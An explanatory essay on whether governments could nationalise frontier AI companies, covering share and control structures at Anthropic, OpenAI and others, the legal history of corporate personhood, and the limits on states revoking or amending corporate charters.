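# Could Governments Nationalise AI Companies? Powers of Takeover and the Legal Basis of the Corporation

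## What does it mean for a government to take over a company, and what does an AI company consist of?

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company, or of control over it, from private owners to the state. Governments have done this to railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields, sometimes paying the owners and sometimes not. Lawyers call any compulsory acquisition of property by a state, paid or unpaid, expropriation. In the United States this power is usually called eminent domain, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires a government that takes private property for public use to pay "just compensation", normally the property's fair market value. Since about 2024, politicians, researchers and people in the industry have argued over whether governments could or should use such powers on the few firms that build the most advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much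 of that argument depends on what a company is in law and which parts of an AI company a state can take.

### Shares, votes and boards

A corporation, or company, is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It is created by a charter, which was once a special grant from a monarch or legislature and is now a routine filing with a public registrar.

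The owners hold shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote, a claim on part of the profits, and a claim on part of whatever is left if the company closes. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the business themselves, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Whoever can elect a majority of the board therefore controls the company. An equity stake, meaning ownership of part of a company through its shares, gives control only to the extent that the shares carry votes.

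Shareholders do not own the company's property. Even someone who holds every share in an airline does not own its aeroplanes, because the airline does. A government can therefore take either a company's shares or its assets, with different results. If it takes the shares, the company remains the same legal person, with the same bank accounts, contracts, debts and lawsuits, and the state replaces the shareholders, who receive the compensation. If it takes the assets, it gets only the things it lists. The debts stay with the company, which receives the compensation and still belongs to its shareholders.

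Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the simple example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million. Taking 51% would cost $102 million and bring the same power to hire and fire directors and executives, though the remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their holdings too. The 51% figure depends on each share carrying one vote, which is mostly not the case at the big AI companies.

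### The degrees of state control

Regulation is the mildest form of government control over a company, and outright purchase is one of the strongest. Regulation leaves ownership and management alone. The state sets rules for a class of firms, such as a duty to test a model before release, and each company works out how to comply.

A compulsory order is narrower and more intrusive, because an official directs one firm to do one specific thing. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, for instance by requiring a manufacturer to fill a government order before its other customers' orders.

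A government can also hold a veto, often through a golden share, which gives the state special rights regardless of the share's financial size. The government can then block decisions such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the closure of a plant, but it cannot make the company do anything new. A minority stake, by contrast, brings money and usually votes, but no power to block decisions. A government with 10% of the shares receives a tenth of any dividend, but the other shareholders can always outvote it. Its influence is informal and comes largely from its power to award contracts and licences.

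Under temporary management, the state runs a company without formally taking ownership of it. Shareholders keep their shares but lose their say in how the company is run. The American form is conservatorship, in which a government agency takes charge of a troubled company. A federal agency did this with the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

The state can also buy the company's shares, by agreement or by compulsion, and so own an operating business. Finally, it can seize the assets, taking the factories, patents or files and leaving the company as a shell with a claim for compensation.

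These steps run roughly from the least interference with private property to the most. Ranking them by control over the company's day-to-day conduct would give a different order. A conservator makes all of the company's decisions without owning any shares, whereas a 10% shareholding may not let a government decide anything. A single well-targeted order under the DPA could change a company's conduct more than a large shareholding would.

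### What an AI company consists of

An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The company also has code for training and running models, and a great deal of know-how about which methods work, some of it in documents and some only in people's heads.

American governments can seize anything from land to patents, copyrights and company stock, as Porcaro notes, and the Fifth Amendment requires them to pay but does not otherwise limit what they may take. That includes model weights and code. It is doubtful whether copyright covers weights, so companies protect them chiefly as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property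 under the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that requires just compensation. Unlike a steel mill, weights and code can be copied, so a government can take a copy and leave the company with its own. It is then unclear how much of the owner's property the government has taken.

A state that acquires a company acquires its employment contracts, but the staff are not property and can leave. Most American employees can resign whenever they like, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also forbids forced labour. Porcaro lists engineers leaving among the likely complications of any seizure. For a firm whose know-how is partly unwritten, staff may be the most important thing the government wants but cannot buy.

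An AI company controls its copies of its data, but authors and publishers hold copyright in much of the text, and customers have contractual and privacy rights over what they upload. A government that takes the company's rights in its data would by default be bound by the same restrictions.

An AI company can hold a lot of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the company's stock-market filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A government would gain nothing by taking cash and paying just compensation for it in cash, so a state that wants a company's money has to tax it. Anyone who buys the company's shares, however, pays for the cash it holds and gets that cash with the company.

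Contract rights are property too, and a state can take them, but they come with obligations. This matters most for computers, which specialist AI developers mostly rent from cloud companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. A government that took Anthropic's shares would take on that bill along with the right to use the machines. If it took only the assets Anthropic owns, it would have the weights but few of the computers needed to run them at scale, and would have to rent machines or take them from somebody else. This problem is smaller at Google and Meta, which own large data centres. A state can therefore lawfully take some extremely valuable information from a specialist AI developer, but the developer's staff belong to no one and much of the hardware it uses belongs to other companies.

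### Who owns and controls the main AI companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document an American company files before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Class E goes to employees other than the founders, carries no economic rights and votes only on limited matters.

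The remaining two classes decide who runs the company and have no claim on its profits. Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as having five financially disinterested members. The trust uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. Class F is also a single share, and it belongs to a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

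*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives details of Anthropic's ownership and control that bear on a takeover. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the founders' company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Amazon and Google hold some of the non-voting Class N shares. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own very roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's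 share counts.

The trust and the founders have unequal power. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

A government could not gain control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the open market. Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, so a government that bought all of them would have spent most of the company's value and still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Porcaro argues that a government could instead try to seize just the T and F shares, which have almost no financial value but carry almost all the control, for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro allows that this would be novel and that a court might be sceptical.

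Anthropic's Class A shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set aside up to a fifth of the offering for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so a government that took it over would now have to compensate ordinary savers too.

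OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation holds about 26% of the stock, and its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Its control comes from a separate power to appoint the directors. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that followed the restructuring closely, describes this as a sole right to hire directors and a non-exclusive right to fire them, along with authority to halt the release of a model on safety grounds. As at Anthropic, a government could buy out every investor except the Foundation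 and still have no right to appoint the board.

Microsoft was the largest outside shareholder at the time of OpenAI's restructuring. It received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). That access is a contract right, so it would remain in force if a state took OpenAI's shares. OpenAI has since named Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the anchor investors in a further funding round. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 without deciding when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

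The other three developers' AI businesses are each part of a much larger company. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, and nobody outside Alphabet can buy shares in it. Alphabet's Class A stock carries one vote per share, its Class B stock, for founders and other company leaders, carries ten, and its Class C stock carries none. xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Meta's AI unit is a division of Meta and has no shares of its own. Porcaro reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of its votes.

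A government that wanted one of these three AI operations could take control of the parent company, and with it a search engine, a satellite network or several of the world's largest social networks. Or it could take only the AI assets, but it would then have to decide which of the engineers, chips and data centres shared with the rest of the company belong to the AI business.

### How the question became practical

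In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expected companies to join through something like a defence contract or joint venture, without literal confiscation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treated a "US National Project", an idea they credited to Aschenbrenner and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of four main paths for AI, and judged it unacceptably dangerous. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the terms of military use of its models, and officials raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to make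 the largest AI firms hand over half their stock as a tax, and three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports both announcements, along with the objection of David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, that nationalisation would fuse corporations with the state. Lichtenberg also cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already held equity, golden shares or warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

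## Where did corporate legal personhood come from, and is it a grant from the state?

An AI company can own its model weights because it has legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans get that capacity at birth, but an organisation has to acquire it through some legal step. Many lawyers have concluded that a corporation exists only by a grant from the state, a view called the concession theory. Anyone who accepts it may be tempted to go further and argue that the state has a claim on whatever the corporation earns. The idea behind the theory is much older than the business company.

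### Roman clubs and a pope's fiction

Roman law allowed several kinds of group to own things in common, including towns and collegia, which were associations of priests, craftsmen or people saving for their funerals. The jurist Gaius, writing around 161 AD, explained that such a body could have common property, a common chest and an agent to act for it, as a city did. About half a century later, Ulpian stated a rule that still defines a company: a debt owed to the group is not owed to its members, and the members do not owe the group's debts.

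It is less clear whether a Roman group needed the state's consent. Gaius wrote that the law did not let just anybody form one, and that statutes, decrees of the Senate and imperial enactments restricted the practice. Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, for generations the standard account of English law, inferred that the members of a Roman corporation created it by agreeing to, provided that no law forbade it. The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, took Gaius to mean that the group's existence depended on legislation, and noted that Gaius wrote while the empire was centralising. The conduct of the emperors fits both readings, because a ruler can have the power to ban a club whether or not he is the source of its existence. Around 110 AD, for example, Trajan refused to let Pliny, the governor of Bithynia,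 set up a fire brigade of 150 men, on the grounds that such clubs tended to become political.

Dewey, citing the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, notes that no Roman text directly calls a group a person. Church lawyers took that step in the thirteenth century. Pope Innocent IV (1243–1254) ruled that the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter, the body of priests that runs a cathedral, because a chapter was only a name and had neither a body nor a will. Theologians of the time defined a person as an individual being with reason, so a chapter could be a person only by a fiction, in Latin *persona ficta*. Dewey points out that the ruling took no power from the pope, since the Church could still excommunicate every priest in the chapter individually. The fiction also let monasteries own land although each monk had taken a vow of poverty.

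Innocent's doctrine described what a group is but did not settle who may create one. Dewey traces the claim that only the state can do so to a different conflict, between kings who were building national states and the guilds, self-governing towns and religious orders that had power of their own. The quickest way to subordinate these groups was to treat them as conspiracies unless they could show a royal grant. Dewey quotes the legal scholar Ernst Freund, who described a vague theory in medieval England that communal bodies were illegal without a royal licence or very long usage. From the fifteenth century, lawyers added a technical rule that an unauthorised group had no capacity to act as a corporation.

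### Royal charters

By the eighteenth century, English doctrine firmly held that a corporation could not be created without the king's consent, which Blackstone called "absolutely necessary". He had explanations for several cases that fitted this badly. The City of London could produce no founding charter, so lawyers presumed that one had existed and been lost. That presumption is better evidence of the theory's influence on lawyers than of how London became a corporation. The chancellor of Oxford University often incorporated companies of local tradesmen, but Blackstone said he did so only as the king's instrument. Under Elizabeth I, Parliament had incorporated in advance every hospital that a charitable donor might found, because legal fees were deterring small donors. Blackstone treated this as an unusual intrusion on a royal power, which the monarch could have prevented.

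Blackstone used the example of a college to explain what incorporation added. Without it, the scholars could pray and study together for as long as they agreed, but could not make rules that bound anyone. If a donor gave land to twenty of them, they would have to convey it again every time one died or left. Once the king incorporated them, they became one person in law, with a name, a seal and the power to sue, hold land, make by-laws and replace departing members indefinitely. Blackstone compared this person to the Thames, which remains the same river although its water changes every instant.

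A charter could also grant much more than personhood. In 1600 Elizabeth I incorporated a group of London merchants as the East India Company and gave it the sole right among her subjects to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charters from Charles II later in the century let the company keep forts, try people in its settlements, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal under a grant from the Mughal emperor. The concession theory fits the company's monopoly and its power to make war, since merchants cannot give themselves either by agreement. But this does not show that their ability to own ships jointly also came from the state. The charter combined personhood with delegated powers of government, whereas a modern company gets personhood without those powers.

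The leading English case on corporate existence concerned a charity. Thomas Sutton, a rich moneylender and coal-mine owner, obtained a charter from James I to found a hospital for the poor and a school at the Charterhouse in London, and died soon afterwards. Other heirs claimed the property, arguing that when the king sealed the charter there was no working hospital, master or definite site, so he had incorporated nothing and Sutton's gift had no recipient.

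In the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), the judges rejected the argument that a hospital had to exist before it could be incorporated. Edward Coke, who reported the case, wrote that a planned hospital was enough, because a corporation is "invisible, immortal, & resteth only in intendment and consideration of the Law". Fitting out the building was only the "mechanical part". Coke wrote that a corporation needed lawful authority, people to incorporate, a name, a place and adequate words, though the words didn't have to follow a set formula. The authority could come from the common law, Parliament, a royal charter or immemorial usage. Once incorporated, the body automatically had the power to sue and buy land, among others.

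According to the historian David Chan Smith, whose research is the subject of Legal History Blog's *Smith on the First Common-Law Corporation Case* (2022), this is among the oldest cases that corporate lawyers in Britain and America still cite. Lord Templeman relied on it in the House of Lords almost four centuries later, though he called Coke's report largely incomprehensible. The case settled that a corporation can exist before it has any premises or activity, which is why a lawyer today can create a company in an afternoon and decide later what it will do.

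### From favour to filing

New York made incorporation routine for manufacturers in 1811. Any five people who wanted to make certain goods, such as cloth or glass, could form a corporation by filing a certificate with the secretary of state. The company could have up to $100,000 in capital and last for 20 years.

Britain moved later and in stages, as *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes. Before 1844, manufacturers could not generally incorporate, and large firms operated as joint stock companies, which had transferable shares but were legally much like partnerships. From 1844 they could incorporate by registration, but their shareholders were still personally liable for the company's debts. An Act of 1855 made limited liability generally available, so that shareholders risked only what they had agreed to put in. The Companies Act 1862 consolidated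 the system. Under it, any seven people with a lawful purpose could form a company by signing and registering a memorandum.

*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) tested how far the courts would treat a company as legally separate from its owner. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold the business to a new company in which Salomon held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. Salomon's wife and five children held one share each, making up the seven members the law required. The company also owed Salomon £10,000, secured on its assets. When the company failed, the secured debt used up all its remaining assets, and unsecured suppliers, who were owed more than £7,000, got nothing. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name, and the lower courts agreed that Salomon should pay.

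The House of Lords unanimously reversed the lower courts. The Act required seven members but did not require them to be independent of one another or to hold a substantial stake. Once registered, the company was a separate legal person from Salomon, even though he controlled it completely. No official had considered whether the business deserved legal personhood or whether the public would benefit. The state's role had shrunk to publishing the conditions for incorporation and keeping the register.

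### Three theories of what a corporation is

Legal scholars spent much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries arguing over what kind of thing a corporation is. In 1840 the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the classic statement of the view that it is an artificial person created by the state. He reasoned that a human being's body is visible proof of a claim to have rights. An artificial person has no such proof, and only the will of the supreme power can supply it. Savigny thus combined Innocent's idea that a corporation is a fictional person with the kings' demand for a grant. Chief Justice John Marshall's 1819 description of a corporation as "the mere creature of law" has the same origins. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak treat that description as part of the basic American rule until well into the twentieth century. Dewey insisted that the fiction and the grant are logically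 separate ideas, because someone can hold that corporations are real and still hold that their powers come from the state.

Otto von Gierke, another German jurist, rejected both ideas. He argued that groups develop purposes and make decisions of their own, and that they exist before the law recognises them. Maitland, who introduced Gierke to English readers, summarised the claim by calling such a group "a living organism and a real person". On this view, a group no more needs state registration to exist than a baby does. Both men had considerable influence in the United States, where their writings inspired Freund and Dewey, among others, according to *A matter of discretion*, a study of American legal thought between 1890 and 1929.

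Economists later produced a third account. Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that a company is a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among investors, managers, workers, suppliers and customers. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American legal scholars, applied this to corporate law, which on their account mostly supplies standard terms that the parties would otherwise have to write themselves. If so, the state gives a company little more than a printer of blank tenancy agreements gives to landlords. Savigny had also called the corporation a fiction, but he concluded that it must therefore owe its existence to the state, whereas Jensen and Meckling saw only private agreements behind it.

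Dewey had warned in 1926 that these theories would not settle practical questions. He argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, namely a unit that bears rights and duties. Calling a company a person does not make it resemble a human, just as calling a wine dry does not give it the properties of dry solids. In his view, lawyers went wrong by looking for an inner essence, such as a will, that a thing must have before it can be a person. He thought they should instead ask what specific consequences follow from giving a particular body particular rights.

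Dewey's evidence was who had used each theory, and for what purpose. Lawyers had argued that trade unions were real persons in order to make them pay damages, and others had argued the same to defend unions against outside control. Opponents of unions denied their personality to make collective bargaining harder, while supporters denied it to protect union funds from lawsuits. Even the concession theory, which seems to favour strict control, can leave corporations with very wide powers, because a legislature can grant them and judges can interpret them generously. The fiction theory at first served a pope who could excommunicate every member of a chapter. It later served shareholders, who were much harder to hold to account, because a corporation without a soul could deny having done wrong.

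This seems right, and it should make anyone suspicious of an argument that goes straight from "the state creates corporations" to a particular policy. But not every question about the state's role is only about words. Some features of a company might be impossible without the state, and we can use Dewey's own method to examine each one.

### What people could build without the state

Hansmann and Kraakman, who taught law at Yale and Harvard, asked which features of a company its founders could have arranged by contract. English history suggests that limited liability was one of them, at least for debts to people who deal with the firm voluntarily. By 1844 England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, and joint stock status alone gave none of them a statutory right to limited liability. Many printed "Limited" after their names and put clauses in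 their contracts under which creditors agreed not to pursue shareholders. A court upheld such a clause in 1852. In 1854 another court refused to enforce a clause that appeared only in the company's founding document, even against creditors who knew about it, so each creditor had to agree.

Contracts could also set managers' duties, voting rules and the right to sell shares. On these points the contract theorists have a good case.

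They have a much weaker one on protecting the company's assets from its owners' private creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman call this protection affirmative asset partitioning, and it is roughly the reverse of limited liability. Suppose a baker owes money to a flour supplier and also, privately, to a mortgage lender. Ordinarily both creditors have an equal claim on everything the baker owns. To give the supplier first claim on the ovens, the baker would have to persuade every private creditor, present and future, to give up their equal claim. The supplier could not tell whether the baker had done so. The baker would be most tempted to skip a signature when close to ruin and desperate for a loan, which is when the promise would matter most.

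The scheme becomes unworkable with many owners. Every owner would need waivers from every private creditor, and any owner who skipped this step would get the whole benefit of an easier private loan while the others bore most of the cost. The business could also be broken up, because joint owners can normally demand that their property be divided or sold. The creditors of a bankrupt owner take over that right, and American courts do not enforce agreements to give it up permanently.

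Corporate law removes these problems by letting the company own assets in its own name and giving the creditors who contracted with it first claim on them. A bankrupt shareholder's creditors get only the shares. If a large investor in Anthropic went bankrupt, the investor's lenders could sell its stock, but they could not seize Anthropic's model weights or force the company to close. Private agreements cannot reproduce this rule because it binds people who never agreed to it. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that organisational law is at its core property law, and that a modern market economy could manage without the rest of organisational law but not without the property-law part.

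Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls this the dominant view among business law scholars. *Ernst Freund as Precursor of the Rational Study of Corporate Law* finds much of the argument in a little-known book that Freund published in 1897.

The political theorist David Ciepley (2013) defends the concession view on similar grounds in *Beyond Public and Private*. Ciepley argues that governments give corporations both their personhood in dealings with outsiders and their authority over their own members and staff. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments" because private people organise and finance them, but only a government can confer the powers they run on. A companion essay, *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, adds that capitalists do not own most factories, as people imagine, because those factories belong to corporations and not to any natural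 person. This matches the legal position in *Salomon* and weakens the claim that interfering with a company is the same as interfering with its shareholders' own belongings.

This shows that companies need law that binds strangers, but not that they need the state's permission to exist. In Britain and America, two people become partners simply by going into business together for profit, without a charter or a filing. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that partnership law also gives the firm's creditors first claim on the firm's assets, though it protects the firm less well against being broken up. Courts can therefore provide this essential feature without any official granting it. Other property rights also bind strangers. A homeowner can keep out people who never agreed to stay out, and relies on courts and police to do so. If relying on public enforcement made a company a concession, it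 would make home ownership one too.

Supplying such rules does cost something. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire asked why small businesses now routinely become separate legal entities when they seldom did in the past. Part of their answer is that a workable form of asset shielding is expensive to establish, because somebody has to enact and enforce the rules. Governments can reasonably charge for that and attach conditions. But this is an argument for fees and regulation, and it applies to land registries as well.

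### Is a grant open to everyone still a privilege?

The usual reply to the concession theory is that general incorporation laws removed its premise. Other merchants could not get a charter like the East India Company's, and the company owed its profits partly to their exclusion. A company that anyone can form by filing a document has no such advantage, and the registrar must accept any applicant who meets the conditions. Dewey similarly argued in a footnote that suspicion of corporations made sense when they were few and mostly huge trading companies, whose "rights" really were monopolies and immunities, and that the vocabulary of privilege lingered after incorporation had become the usual way to do business.

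The reply rebuts the idea that today's founders have received a special favour from the state, but it is weaker where a company's legal form harms outsiders. A supplier can ask for a guarantee or a higher price before dealing with a limited company. Someone the company poisons or runs over has no such opportunity, and usually bears any loss the company cannot cover. Shareholders' protection from such losses comes from the state rather than from any bargain, and making it available to everybody does not compensate the victim. Hansmann and Kraakman regard it as a historical accident of doubtful value and propose making shareholders liable to such victims in proportion to their holdings. For a firm whose products might cause damage far beyond its means to pay, the argument supports compulsory insurance or some personal liability for shareholders, but not a transfer of the shares to the government.

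### Creating the form and owning the proceeds

It is largely true that the state creates the corporate form, in the sense that legislatures and courts supply rules that founders could not write for themselves. The further claim that the state therefore owns what corporations earn needs its own argument, because someone who supplies a legal form does not normally acquire what other people put into it.

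English law distinguished creating a corporation from owning its property even while it held the concession theory in its strictest form. Blackstone explained that a college or hospital had two founders: the king, who incorporated it, and the donor, who gave it land and money. The right to inspect the charity and correct its abuses went to the donor and the donor's heirs, because the property would otherwise have been theirs. Towns and trading companies had no such donor and answered to the king, but he had to act through the Court of King's Bench and according to the common law. As their creator, the Crown could supervise them but did not own their goods.

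The same division applies to a company such as Anthropic. Investors put in the money, staff did the work and customers pay the bills, while Delaware accepted the filing. Governments take part of the proceeds in tax, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911) that Congress may tax the doing of business in corporate form, but governments also tax partnerships and individuals, whom they did not create. Ciepley, who goes about as far as any modern writer in tracing corporate power to government, concludes that corporations need their own legal category, neither public nor private, with rules to match, which is a case for more regulation and fewer corporate rights. Nearly all US business corporations also get their charters from a state, so even a claim based on having created the company would belong to Delaware and not to the federal government.

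The East India Company is the hardest case for this distinction, since it owed the Crown its monopoly and its powers of government as well as its existence. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament took away the company's territories and army, but it did not treat the shareholders' investment as a gift it could take back. Shareholders kept receiving a fixed dividend until 1874, when Parliament redeemed their stock at £200 for every £100 they held.

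## Can a state revoke or rewrite the charter of a company it created?

American states can change or cancel the charters of companies they create, though courts limit how far the changes can go. Chartering a company does not make the state the owner of what the company earns, and cancelling the charter does not give the state the company's property.

### The college whose charter was a contract

The leading case concerns Dartmouth College, which the royal governor of New Hampshire chartered in 1769 with twelve trustees who chose their own successors. The founder's son, John Wheelock, inherited the presidency, fell out with the trustees and lost the post in 1815. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) describes how his efforts to regain it led the state legislature to amend the charter and authorise a new board, which reappointed him. For a time, two rival institutions,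 each with its own students and teachers, claimed to be the lawful corporation.

The legislature's 1816 law renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and his council fill the new seats. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had joined the new board and kept the charter, the seal and the account books. New Hampshire's highest court ruled for Woodward, reasoning that the college served the public and was therefore a public institution that the legislature could reorganise.

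The US Constitution forbids states from passing any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the college's charter was a contract and that New Hampshire had impaired it. Donors had asked the Crown for a charter and promised money in return, and they handed over the property once the Crown granted it. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that this exchange had "every ingredient of a complete and legitimate contract". He conceded that the men who wrote the Constitution had probably not been thinking of college charters, but found that the clause's wording covered them.

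Marshall also rejected the idea that usefulness to the public makes an institution public. A legislature could rearrange a town or county as it liked because those bodies exercise the powers of government. A privately funded college did not exercise such powers, however much the public gained from it. On this reasoning, an AI company would not become public property because its products matter to everyone. In the same opinion, which stopped a state from altering a corporation, Marshall described a corporation as "the mere creature of law", the most famous American statement of the concession theory.

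### The power that legislatures kept

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but showed legislatures how to avoid it. Cotter notes in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)* that Story's separate opinion said a state could reserve the power to amend a charter by writing a clause into it. New York's revised statutes of 1828 made every future charter subject to alteration, suspension and repeal at the legislature's discretion, and most other states adopted similar clauses in the following decades. The historian Leonard Levy points out in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* that the Court has never overruled the doctrine. But the doctrine now protects few business corporations, because nearly all of them accepted charters that already contained such a clause.

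Delaware's version is section 394 of its General Corporation Law, which lets the legislature amend or repeal the whole law whenever it chooses. According to FindLaw's *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*, the law and all its amendments are part of every corporation's charter, except where they are inapplicable. By incorporating in Delaware, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in advance to any later changes to this law.

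The Supreme Court worked out the limits of reserved powers in the decades after the Civil War, mostly in cases about railways. In *Shields v. Ohio* (1877) it let Ohio cap a railway's passenger fares, but said that changes to a charter had to be reasonable, made in good faith and consistent with the purpose for which the company was formed. Congress had reserved the power to amend the charters of the transcontinental railways, and in the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879) the Court let it make them set aside money towards their debts to the government. The justices all agreed that a reserved power could not be used to "take away property already acquired under the operation of the charter".

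In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), Massachusetts had repealed outright the charter of a company that ran freight wagons on rails through Boston's streets, and had allowed a new company to take over its tracks if it paid compensation. A shareholder sued and lost, because the state had reserved the power to repeal the charter and so could end the company's existence and its right to use the streets. But the Court said that repeal did not destroy the company's property or contracts, or the shareholders' interest in them. A state with a reserved power can therefore withdraw the corporate form and any special privileges it granted, but must leave what the company bought or built.

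Two rules in Delaware's constitution limit this power further. The legislature cannot amend a business corporation's charter by a special act, so it would have to change the rules for a whole class of companies, and a class that only Anthropic fitted would invite a lawsuit. Changes to the corporation law also need a two-thirds vote of all members of each house. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1 of Title 8*, the 1967 rewrite of that law, records this majority at its head.

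Within those limits, Delaware could still, for example, alter the duties of directors at every public benefit corporation or cap the number of votes per share. A cap would threaten the single share through which Anthropic's founders control the general vote. The founders would argue that this control is already their property, and the nineteenth-century cases do not settle whether votes count as property in that sense.

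States have also restricted companies without changing their charters. Mississippi chartered a lottery company in 1867 for 25 years and banned lotteries soon afterwards. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court upheld the ban, because no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A state that thought a kind of AI model was dangerous would have a better chance of defending a ban on it than a rewritten charter.

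### Delaware's leverage, and Washington's lack of it

Delaware charters Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, but it would risk driving companies away if it used its power over charters aggressively. Fees and taxes from companies pay for a large part of its state budget, and a company can leave by a vote of its board and a majority of its voting stock. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas within weeks, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move that June. (Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the pay package.) In March 2025 Delaware used its reserved power in companies' favour, amending its corporation law to make deals with controlling shareholders harder to challenge in court, partly to stop other companies from leaving.

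None of the main AI developers has a federal charter that the government could amend or revoke. Congress can charter corporations, and already does so for national banks. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, would have required every company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter, which a federal office could have revoked for repeated and egregious lawbreaking. It never came to a vote. A similar requirement for AI developers would give the federal government the power over their charters that Delaware now holds, without the fear that companies would move to another state.

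### Forfeiting a charter

A government can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has misused it. The old procedure was quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority", a royal writ that required its target to prove its right to the powers it was using. In 1683 Charles II's lawyers used it to strip the City of London of its charter, citing unlawful market tolls and a printed petition that criticised the king. The Crown then chose the city's officers until the revolution of 1688, and Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690. A government can therefore use forfeiture to punish its opponents.

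American states inherited the procedure. Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. A single offence is unlikely to be enough, since in cases from the 1950s the court looked for a sustained course of fraud, immorality or lawbreaking. Delaware companies lose their charters every year for unpaid taxes, but they can get them back by paying.

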